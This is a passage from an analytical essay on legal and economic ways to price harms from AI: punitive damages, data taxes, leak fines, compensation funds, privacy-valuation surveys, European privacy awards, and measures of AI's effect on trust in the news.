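An award stays within a nine-to-one limit only if the compensable harm is at least a ninth of the uncompensable harm. In the companion app example, that limit would reduce the total from $1 billion to $450 million, and a one-to-one limit would reduce it to $50 million. The limits therefore reduce awards most in the cases Weil cares about most, where a small injury reveals a very large risk.

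The State Farm decision also undermines the simple multiplier. Utah's courts had found that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, so the multiplier would justify $50 billion in damages on a $1 million loss. The Supreme Court said this rate had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs. But as Sharkey points out, the Court also said a higher ratio might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect. That exception could help a user whose messages a company secretly sold, but a user harmed by a widely reported leak would have difficulty using it.

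In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court reduced punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez spill to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. A jury had awarded $5 billion, and an appeals court had halved it. The Court chose the lower sum partly because juries typically awarded less in punitive damages than in compensation. Polinsky and Shavell's theory might have supported an even smaller sum, since the spill was sure to be noticed. The decision applied maritime law, so it doesn't bind states in AI cases, but defendants will cite it.

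A separate rule may be a bigger obstacle than the ratios. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that states may not use punitive damages to "punish a defendant for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties" (quoted in Colby 2008). Sharkey's plan, which predates the decision, is more likely to survive because it compensates nonparties instead of punishing the company on their behalf. Weil's formula would be harder to defend because almost the whole charge is for risks to people outside the lawsuit.

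Weil acknowledges that his proposal requires new law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, he still advocated such damages, together with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A state can't override the constitutional limits, but it could write the charge into a statute. The 1919 railroad case allowed a statutory award of about 114 times the loss, although modern courts might not accept that ratio when the total is $1 billion.

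### Disagreement about the probabilities

Even without these limits, a jury would need a figure for N. Weil would have experts test how likely an AI system is to be capable of a particular harm, and how likely it is to cause that harm if it is capable. Multiplying these two probabilities by the size of the harm, then adding up the results for different harms, gives a minimum for N. The jury could choose any risk estimate that a reasonable person with the company's information could have made when the company trained or released the system.

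That range could be very wide. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 percent. The participants had months to persuade one another but barely changed their estimates. If two experts disagreed by the same ratio about N in the companion app case, one would support $10 million per plaintiff and the other about $1.3 million. Jurors who respond strongly to the amount a lawyer requests would probably respond to such estimates too.

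Weil could reply, as Carson does for surveys, that leaving out the risk means treating it as zero. The reply has the same weakness here, but it is more persuasive for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as data leaks, which insurers can study by the thousands. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to study.

### Taxing data

Officials can charge for risk without waiting for a lawsuit. Ben-Shahar recommends this for "data pollution" because the people who hand over data are often not the ones it harms. Someone who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals information about her relatives, and a chatbot user may describe a friend's illness. Asking the user for consent does not protect the friend. If the friend suffers a loss, she may be unable to trace it to a company, just as people living near several factories could seldom prove whose smoke had made them ill.

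One of Ben-Shahar's proposals is a tax on collecting personal data. Legislators would set the rate and the government would receive the money. The rate could be higher for health records than for location data, and higher for a social network that collects health records than for a hospital that needs them. He would formally charge users instead of companies, to show that giving away data can harm others. Taxing companies would have a similar economic effect, since they would pass on much of the cost to users.

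He admits that finding the right rate may be impossible. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, though economists disagree about how much. But a message about dinner plans and one about suicide can do very different amounts of harm, even if they cost a chatbot company the same to store. Data also has public benefits, such as helping researchers track disease, and a high tax would discourage those uses.

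Ben-Shahar's fallback is a small tax, which would at least make companies think about whether they need the data. At one cent a message, the 300 million messages exposed in the Chat & Ask AI leak would have cost $3 million to collect. That might persuade a company to stop storing old chats, but if the expected harm was $75 million, the tax would cover 4 percent of it. A company would also pay the same tax whether it encrypted every message or left its database open.

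### Fining leaks

A fine for each leak can reward good security. Ben-Shahar proposes setting the fine in advance at the expected harm per exposed person. For stolen Social Security numbers, he cites an average loss of about $1,500 per identity theft victim and a 14 to 30 percent chance that an exposed person becomes a victim, which gives a fine of $210 to $450 per exposed person. The government would not have to find the victims or divide the money among them.

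Under this approach, the fine for the 2017 breach at the credit reporting company Equifax, which exposed about 143 million people, would have been between $30 billion and $64 billion. Ben-Shahar says total liability should equal total harm, but this fine alone would have been roughly two to four times the $16.8 billion he cites as an estimate of all identity fraud in the United States in a year. Equifax settled with regulators in 2019 for up to $700 million, or about $5 a person.

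The calculation probably overstates the harm because some of the people whose data Equifax leaked would have become victims of identity theft anyway. According to the same article, 15 percent of people experience it at some point in their lives. Thieves could also have found the same numbers in other leaks. The fine should cover only the increase in risk. If the breach raised each person's chance of identity theft by 2 percentage points, for example, the fine would be $30 a person, or $4.3 billion.

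These figures show that fines for even a well-studied harm can differ by a factor of 15. The harm from leaked chatbot conversations would be even harder to price, because the $1,500 figure measures the financial cost of identity theft but not embarrassment. A regulator would need to take a value for embarrassment from a survey, a damage schedule or past awards before multiplying it by a probability.

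A fine also deters only companies that will pay it, and European regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI. Ben-Shahar proposes compulsory insurance. Insurers would set premiums according to each company's risk, much like a tax, and they already inspect clients' security and try to break into their systems to test them. Insurers would pay whoever was entitled to the fine or damages. But they charge for what a company may have to pay, so premiums won't reflect a decline in trustworthy news unless the law makes companies pay for it.

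### When rules work better than lawsuits

A government could also require companies to take precautions instead of charging them for harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they will face a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage because they usually know their products better than officials do. Lawsuits also cost money only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. Regulation works better when victims are too scattered to sue or cannot prove what caused their loss, and when a company may be unable to pay, like Character.AI's owner, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A company with $50 million in assets has no more financial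 reason to prevent a $1 billion harm than a $50 million one, because either would take everything it has.

By these standards, data security is well suited to regulation. Victims rarely know about their losses, and officials can learn which precautions work. Setting a rule also requires a less exact estimate of harm than setting a fine. A regulator can justify requiring a $2 million security system if it is confident that the system would prevent more than $2 million of harm, even if it can't tell whether the true figure is $10 million or $100 million.

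The case is weaker for the design of AI models, where nobody has a reliable list of precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. He thinks developers are better placed than officials to find the right precautions, and that liability gives them a reason to look. This is a strong argument when the injured can sue, but it doesn't apply to the harms he agrees tort law can't reach.

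Governments can use both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining them is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. For a companion chatbot, a law could require basic protections for suicidal users and leave the company liable for dangers that only its own staff could have discovered.

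### Compensation funds

A compensation fund collects money from a whole industry and pays victims without a trial over who was at fault. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) presents such funds as a faster alternative to lawsuits over AI agents. In January 2026, Tran examined pooled funds for AI harms that cross borders, using the compensation schemes for nuclear power and vaccines as models. Tran does not propose a specific design, so these older schemes are the best guide to how an AI fund might work.

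The US oil spill fund gets much of its money from a tax on oil, which Congress set at 5 cents a barrel and later raised to 9 cents. It pays for cleanup and damage when the polluter is unknown or refuses to pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Government agencies, trustees and people with losses can receive payments. The fund can therefore help victims quickly while known polluters remain liable.

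Nuclear operators raise most of the money for compensating victims only after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor's owner must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every owner contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available to victims. Each company therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. Weil objects that the law also caps what operators owe, which makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

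The vaccine fund is a closer model for compensating distress, because it pays for pain and suffering. A tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against funds the payments. People with listed injuries don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless, but Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. An AI fund could likewise list conditions such as severe depression after heavy use of a companion chatbot, but experts would first have to agree on when the chatbot had probably caused them.

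Tran also questions whether taxpayers should support such a fund for AI. Governments help insure vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone, and many AI products have no comparable public benefit. A levy on AI companies would avoid the need for taxpayer support as long as it covered the claims.

To set the levy, the fund's managers would need to predict those claims. Suppose they expect leaks to affect 5 million people a year and plan to pay each person $100. The fund would need $500 million a year, or $1 per user if the industry has 500 million users. The levy depends on the $100 figure, which must come from one of the other methods. If a court later decided that $30 was enough, the levy would be more than three times what the fund needed.

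A flat levy also does little to deter harm. A careful company and a careless one with the same number of users would pay the same amount, just as the oil tax is the same for a new tanker and a rusty one. The fund could charge more to companies with a history of leaks, or recover its payments from the company at fault. Either would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but recovering payments would bring back the dispute over who caused the harm.

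## Whether people have a stable price for privacy

A levy, a fine and a €100 award all depend on what a typical person loses when her data is exposed. Economists would estimate that loss from what people would pay to keep their data private, or what they would demand for giving it up. A court could use a survey to set damages if people gave similar answers however researchers asked the question. People know far more about their own private information than about wildlife such as Alaskan seabirds, so privacy should be one of the easier non-market losses to survey.

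### Why people ask more than they would pay

Suppose someone has a concert ticket that she could replace for $60. She would pay no more than $60 to avoid losing it, and she would sell it for about the same amount, because she could buy another. Her willingness to pay and willingness to accept are therefore almost equal. But she can't buy a replacement for the secrecy of a message about her debts. She can pay only what her income allows to protect it, but she might demand any amount to give it up.

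The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory predicts this gap. Carson explains that its size depends on how strongly income affects the value people place on something, relative to how easily other purchases can replace it. The harder it is to replace, the wider the gap. In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994), Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein tested this by letting people trade repeatedly. The two prices converged for candy bars and coffee mugs but stayed apart for a reduction in a health risk.

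Psychologists offer a second explanation, *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People lose privacy when they sell it and money when they buy it.

The reason for the gap matters for damages. If the gap exists because privacy has no substitute, both prices are valid and a court only has to choose the right one. If it exists because of how the question is framed, the same person may value the same privacy differently on different days, and it is unclear which value a court should use.

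Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, which they published in final form in 2002, collected 45 studies of the gap. On average, people demanded about seven times what they would pay. The median ratio was only 2.6, because a few extreme results pulled up the average. The ratio depended heavily on what people were valuing:

| What people valued | Average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay |
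|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 |

A court can't expect better survey design to remove the gap. Experiments with real money did not produce significantly lower ratios, and experiments that rewarded honest answers produced higher ones.

### Who owned the data

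Choosing between the two prices means deciding who held the right, because willingness to pay assumes that the company was free to expose a user's messages unless she paid for protection. In Horowitz and McConnell's example of undeveloped land, a ratio of seven between the prices means that roughly seven times as much land would stay undeveloped if the public owned the development rights as if it had to buy them from landowners.

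When a user's messages leak, she usually had a right to keep them private, because the company had promised to protect them or the law required it to. Willingness to accept is therefore the better measure of her loss. Training an AI model on her chats is a harder case. If the terms of service allowed training, the company can argue that she had already given permission and that damages should depend only on what she would have paid for better terms, while she can reply that she never read the terms.

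Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith report, however, that most survey researchers are still reluctant to ask what people would accept, because they doubt the answers and are unsure when the question is appropriate. Using willingness to pay instead is a reasonable precaution when it halves the award, but for privacy it may reduce the award by more than 90 percent.

The best-known survey suggests that people do not have a stable price for privacy. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. For the 25 million users in the Chat & Ask AI leak, a year of privacy would be worth $1.5 billion at the first price and $24 billion at the second. The ratio of 16 between the two prices is well above the average for non-market goods,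 and Winegar and Sunstein call it a "superendowment effect."

Some of the $80 may reflect protest. A person who finds it insulting to sell her data can name a high price in a survey because no real sale depends on her answer. Experiments in which people actually receive money or give up data are a better test.

### Gift cards and Facebook profiles

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Apart from a small control group, every shopper could leave with either of the same two cards. One was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link her purchases to her name. Only the way they presented the choice varied:

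| How the shopper got her choice | Share who took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Chose between the two, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose between the two, with the $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card and could swap it | 9.7% |

About half of the first group refused $2 for their anonymity, but fewer than one in ten of the last group gave up $2 to get it. Hanemann's theory can't explain this, because both groups were choosing between the same two outcomes. Swapping was also easy, because shoppers just dropped one card in a bin and took the other. In the control group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7 percent chose it, so most shoppers were probably paying attention.

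*A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (Anagnostou and Lambrou, 2018) describes an experiment in which two online stores sold similar DVDs. When one store charged €1 less but asked for more personal details, almost everyone bought from it. A defendant could cite this as proof that privacy is worth less than €1, but the shoppers were deciding whether to buy privacy, and they might have refused to sell it for the same euro. That possibility is a good reason to distrust claims that people hardly value privacy. The experiment also involved small sums and shopping records that many people would not mind sharing, whereas someone who has told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts may have firmer views about what her privacy is worth.

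A larger study, *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023), asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much money they would accept for sharing their existing profiles, posts, likes and lists of friends with researchers and advertisers. Each user chose whether to sell at each price on a list. A lottery could make one of those choices real, so a user who overstated her price might miss a sale she wanted.

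Some users saw prices from $0 to $50 and others saw prices from $50 to $100. The lower price list reduced the average valuation by 37 to 53 percent, depending on the type of data. Setting the form to share data by default, rather than not to share it, reduced the average valuation by 14 to 22 percent. The lower list also raised the proportion of people who gave extremely high values or refused to sell at any price, from 15.5 to 21.2 percent. Some people apparently took a low offer as a sign that their data was worth little, while others were offended by it.

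Those refusals make an average hard to calculate. When Lin and Strulov-Shlain counted every value above $100 as exactly $100, the average was $63.90. Counting the about 20 percent of people above that limit at $1,000 instead would raise the average to roughly $244. The oil-spill surveys had the same fat-tail problem, but it is worse here because a refusal to sell has no upper bound.

People who were younger, poorer or less educated asked for less. If a court awarded each victim the price they named, poorer people would therefore get less for the same leak. Awarding everyone the same amount would be fairer, but the court would still have to choose that amount.

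Part of the value people place on privacy may also overlap with other damages. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) separated people's dislike of sharing information from their fear that a company would use it against them financially. The dislike alone averaged only $0.14 to $2.37 for each demographic fact, with large differences between people. If a court already compensates victims for fraud or higher prices, adding a survey value that includes the fear of those losses would charge the company for them twice.

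### What people would pay to keep AI chats private

The newest experiments are about AI systems. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, which differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Respondents could also reject both plans, but Zou left those choices out of the estimates.

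A feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a $1 price change. A promise that no human would review the chats made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar made them about 1 point less likely. Allowing for rounding, the promise was worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

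The values rose with the sensitivity of the task, as one would expect. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive. But nobody paid anything, and the survey measured only willingness to pay, not what users would demand to give up their privacy. If Winegar and Sunstein's ratio of 16 applied here too, users would demand about $180 a month to let people read their chats. Zou, who works for the company Profound, also found that roughly 60 percent of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so those users are unlikely to have had a settled price for preventing it.

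*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which most respondents would not give a chatbot access to their personal data in return for more personalized answers. A researcher who recorded only their willingness to pay would miss these refusals.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tried to measure how much people dislike a data leak apart from the money it might lose them. They offered 610 people a personalized AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings. In some groups, using it might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal. In the comparison groups, a lottery might impose an equal surcharge. The financial risk was the same, so any difference in use should reflect dislike of the leak itself.

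When participants knew that the risk was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, whether the threat was a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 percent, they were less likely to use it under the threat of a leak than under the threat of a surcharge. The experiment therefore supports a non-financial value of about zero or a substantial one, depending on how precisely people know the risk. The vague version is closer to ordinary life, since chatbot companies do not publish the odds of a leak. However, the sums were small, and the data was much less intimate than a year of conversations.

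Across these studies, people's rankings look more reliable than their prices. People demand more money for health data than for demographic data, and they object more to humans reading their data than to its use in training. These rankings are useful for a damage schedule, which starts from a ranking. But to get a dollar amount from the same studies, a court must first choose a starting point, a range of prices and a way to count refusals, and each choice can change the award substantially.

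### What one person's data reveals about others

Even a stable price for privacy would leave out part of the harm. AI models find patterns across many people, so a company can learn things about a person that she never shared. If thousands of people describe their symptoms and their shopping to a chatbot, a model may be able to guess the illness of someone who has revealed only her shopping.

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analyzed the effect on prices in *Too Much Data* (2022). In a simple version of their model with two people, the least that one person will accept for her data, if she expects the other to sell, is:

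price = v × (1 − ρ²)

Here v is the value she places on keeping the information private, and ρ is the correlation between the two people's characteristics. The formula assumes that the data is accurate and that her loss is proportional to how much the company learns about her.

Suppose two sisters each value the privacy of their health data at $100, and the correlation between their data is 0.9. If one sister sells her data, the company learns 81 percent of what it could know about the other. The second sister has only 19 percent of her privacy left, so she may as well sell for $19. If the first sister expects her to sell, she will also accept $19. The company then pays $38 for data that costs the sisters $200 in privacy. If it earns $60 from each sister's data, it makes a profit of $82, but the company and the sisters are $80 worse off in total.

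A low market price for data is therefore poor evidence that people lose little when a company takes it. A survey has the same problem if it asks each person about her own data while everyone else's is already in use. In the example, the two individual prices add up to $38, less than a fifth of the total loss. In the Oklahoma river survey, by contrast, the values of the parts added up to more than the value of the whole.

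A survey could instead ask people what it would be worth to protect everyone's data at once. That would capture the missing harm, but respondents would then be valuing a public good, as in the oil-spill surveys, and the gap between the two prices would probably be widest. Acemoglu and colleagues' model also doesn't give the size of the effect for a particular chatbot, which would require measuring how much one user's messages reveal about other people.

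### What European courts award

European judges have to set damages for lost privacy whether or not people have a stable price for it. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by a violation.

In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sought €1,000 from Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. He was upset that it had linked him to a party, although it had not passed the guess to anyone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a violation alone is not enough for compensation and that the victim must prove some damage, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

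Later decisions made damage easier to establish. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. In September 2025 it ruled that annoyance can count too, if the victim proves it. The court has also ruled that awards under Article 82 can only compensate, so judges may not increase them to punish a company or deter others.

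None of these rulings sets an amount. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the Facebook users whose data outsiders had collected. The man who brought the case had asked for at least €1,000, and a lower court had awarded €250. The judges listed factors such as how sensitive the data was, how many people could see it, how long the loss of control lasted and whether the victim could regain control. They suggested the effort of changing a phone number could serve as a guide. That is closer to a repair cost than to a price for privacy, and it wouldn't work for a leaked conversation, which nobody can change.

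Two months later, in *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court applied a parallel law for EU institutions and awarded a German man the €400 he had requested. He had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a European Commission website, which sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Facebook's parent company in the United States. His award for the disclosure of an IP address to one company was four times the €100 that the earlier court thought might be enough when anyone could find a person's name and phone number online. For 25 million people, the difference between these awards is €7.5 billion.

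Much larger amounts are possible. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, proposes treating privacy harm either as an injury to dignity or as the distress a reasonable person would have felt. Courts could then use amounts from similar cases without examining each victim's feelings. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against governments, has awarded money in about two-thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation, with an average award of €16,000.

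Cofone's approach solves the problem of proof and avoids the instability of surveys. But the choice of comparison then determines the award. Someone whose government has secretly monitored her phone has probably suffered more than someone whose chat titles went to an advertising company. Awarding €16,000 to each of 25 million users would total €400 billion.

The claim in *Lloyd v Google* failed because the UK Supreme Court did not accept loss of control as damage in itself. The court read a 1998 law, since replaced, as compensating only financial loss or distress caused by a violation. The German court's approach would have allowed a modest uniform award for the same kind of intrusion.

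UK law is less restrictive of individual claims. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), which concerned police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses, the Court of Appeal held that data protection claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness and can be based on a well-founded fear of misuse. Victims can also sue for misuse of private information, and judges do compensate loss of control in those claims. In 2015 a judge awarded eight victims of phone hacking by newspapers between £72,500 and £260,250 each. But those victims had proved years of intrusion, and 25 million chatbot users could not prove intrusion one by one.

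### Charging a license fee

If a builder stores equipment on a neighbor's empty land without permission, an English court can make him pay a reasonable rent even though the neighbor lost nothing. Lawyers have tried to apply this idea to data. A company that used people's data without permission would pay the fee they would have agreed on if it had asked.

The lawyers in *Lloyd* also made this argument. Lord Leggatt, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected it as a reading of the 1998 law and added a practical objection. To avoid examining each person's case, the lawyers could claim only for the least that Google had done to any member of the class. That might be placing one tracking file on the phone of someone who visited a single website, and Leggatt thought a license to do only that would be worth nothing.

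A license fee is most plausible when a company uses data on purpose, for example by training a model on chats without permission. Other companies may have paid for similar data, and a judge can examine those contracts. The fee makes little sense for an accidental leak, because no user would sell permission to publish her messages and no company would want to buy it.

Even for deliberate use, the imagined negotiation works only if there is a price both sides would accept. If the user demands $80 a month and the data is worth $2 to the company, they would never have agreed. A judge who assumes a deal anyway has to ignore one side's price. Real contracts are an imperfect guide too, since the effect Acemoglu and colleagues describe may already have lowered their prices.

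A recent American case shows how far the results can diverge. In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Google violated the privacy of about 98 million people by collecting data from apps after they turned off a tracking setting. The users' lawyers asked for more than $31 billion, or about $316 a person. Their expert relied on the $3 a month that Google had paid volunteers to let it track their devices. The jury awarded about $426 million, or roughly $4.30 a person.

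The $3 was a real price, so it is better evidence than a survey answer. But people who would have demanded $80 did not volunteer, so the plaintiffs' figure may have understated a typical user's willingness to accept, even though the jury thought the total was far too high.

### Taking the company's profit

A court can also make a company give up what it gained, a remedy called *disgorgement*. The court then relies on the company's accounts instead of users' feelings, so it doesn't have to choose between $5 and $80. Users may also care about the profit itself. According to *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people were less willing to share their data when the recipient could make money by trading it, and worries about more people seeing the data did not explain this.

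Working out how much of the profit came from the violation is difficult. Anagnostou and Lambrou estimated that Facebook would earn up to $20 in revenue per user in 2017, while investors valued the whole company at about $168 per user. Neither figure is the value of a user's data, because a social network also gains from having more members, including inactive ones. Removing one person's chats from an AI model trained on billions of messages would barely change its performance, so that person's contribution would be close to zero. A court would have to estimate how much all the improperly used chats contributed as a group and then divide that amount.

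After the San Francisco verdict, the lawyers also asked the judge to make Google give up $2.36 billion in profits, or about $24 per user. He refused in January 2026. The lawyers had proposed two very different amounts for the same conduct, one based on a price for data and the other on Google's profit, and the jury had chosen a third.

Profit is a particularly poor measure of damages for a leak, because a careless company usually gains only what it saved on security. In the earlier example, a company saved $2 million by skipping a precaution and caused $10 million of harm. Taking back the $2 million would cover a fifth of the loss. It would also fail to deter the company unless it was certain to be caught, since at worst it would pay back what it had saved.

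## Whether damage to the information ecosystem can be measured and attributed

A court asked to award damages for less reliable news would have to establish that the public lost something, how reliable the news would have been without AI, who caused the difference, what the difference was worth and who may claim it. It would start without an identified loss or defendant, whereas people whose messages leak can at least point to the messages and to the company that lost them.

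### How much AI text there is

The amount of AI-written text people might come across is the easiest thing to measure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5.1 million web pages captured between 2019 and August 2026 and estimates that the share containing text that AI wrote or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent. Since early 2025, the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

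Software that detects AI text misses some of it and flags some human writing. The researchers therefore checked how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with AI, and corrected their estimates accordingly. Those pages are also a good baseline for the amount of AI text.

A page that AI helped to write may be accurate. Almost four-fifths of the growth came from the sites with the fewest important links, including those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. Customers of these businesses lose nothing if a chatbot wrote the home page. On the most widely linked sites, the share was 11.6 percent.

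Estimates for news articles vary a lot. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found AI text in roughly 9 percent of the articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites a study of 15 million news articles in which the proportion written by AI had grown by 57 percent at mainstream outlets by mid-2023, and by 474 percent at misinformation and propaganda sites. The 474 percent increase is more worrying, but it doesn't measure how many people read those sites or believed them. A plaintiff can't count every AI-written page as damage, because a page can be written by AI without harming anyone.

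### How often AI assistants misreport the news

Errors in AI answers are closer to a real injury. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20 percent. The EBU and BBC report that, on the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the BBC's first study and this one.

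Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The chatbots averaged 88 percent, and the best scored 95.6 percent. Accuracy was lower in Hindi, at 79 percent, and fell by 16 to 17 percent on average when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. When a question contained a subtle false detail, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions scored only 19 to 70 percent.

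A plaintiff's expert could therefore cite an error rate of 45 percent and a defendant's expert one of 4.4 percent, both from serious research. Neither rate measures damage, because damage depends on where people would otherwise have gotten their news.

In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

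The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked them about fake images and false claims circulating online. In a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated rules as current.

Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may end up better informed, even if the chatbot is wrong one time in ten. In that case, a court that counted only the chatbot's errors would award damages for a switch that helped the user.

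### Whether AI makes people trust the news less

The best field evidence on trust comes from a study of 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, nearly all of them subscribers (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*). Some readers took a quiz in which they tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs, and others took one in which they had to name the countries where photographs were taken. The first group got only 28 percent right and became noticeably more worried about misinformation.

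Their trust in news outlets, including the Süddeutsche, fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. Yet they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often than the other group over the next three days, and about a third fewer canceled their subscriptions over five months. The researchers think a careful newspaper becomes more valuable when other sources become less reliable, even if people trust it slightly less. They estimate that keeping those subscribers is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. In a follow-up with different people in February 2026, the quiz had no detectable effect on worry about misinformation.

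Subscribers to a respected newspaper are an unusual group, and taking a quiz is very different from seeing fakes for years. Still, a newspaper that sued an AI company for lost trust might have to explain why its readership had grown.

*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) shows a clearer loss. Out of 897 Canadian adults, researchers showed some participants videos about how people can use AI tools to make political disinformation or art. The videos made viewers more likely to call news stories false but no better at identifying the false ones. Doubting true stories is the injury a plaintiff would want to prove, but here a warning about AI caused it, so an AI company could argue that journalists and teachers are responsible for much of the public's distrust.

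People also judge fakes by things other than realism. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order attacks on civilians. Only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it clashed with their politics.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had expected from AI did not happen. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says that the alarm beforehand rested on very little evidence. Both are about tools that are now old. Suzgun and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which conversations with AI shifted people's political attitudes, and the techniques that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. The 2024 results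 are therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless now. But the plaintiff has to prove the harm, and the measured effects on trust are small and sometimes brief.

### What trust would have been without AI

Americans' trust in the news was changing years before ChatGPT appeared. Gallup found that the share with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media rose from 32 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2018, then fell to 34 percent in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and to 28 percent in 2025.

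An expert who extends the trend from 2018 to 2022 would predict trust of about 26 percent in 2025, so AI appears to have raised it by 2 points. An expert who starts the trend in 2016 would predict 35 percent, so AI appears to have lowered trust by 7 points. Both experts use the same poll, and nothing in it justifies choosing one starting year over the other.

Comparing places would be better, but the available comparisons are poor. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which is too short for trust to change much, and Italians could still read what people elsewhere had written with it. Researchers could compare towns that adopted AI quickly with towns that adopted it slowly, but their residents probably also differ in age, education and politics.

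The effect of a single falsehood is much easier to measure than damage to the information ecosystem as a whole. If thousands of people in one county receive a fake call saying that their polling place has moved, researchers can compare turnout there with turnout in similar counties nearby. A plaintiff who sues over that call has a date, a place and a plausible baseline, none of which is available to someone who sues over the state of the news.

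### Dividing the damage among developers, platforms and users

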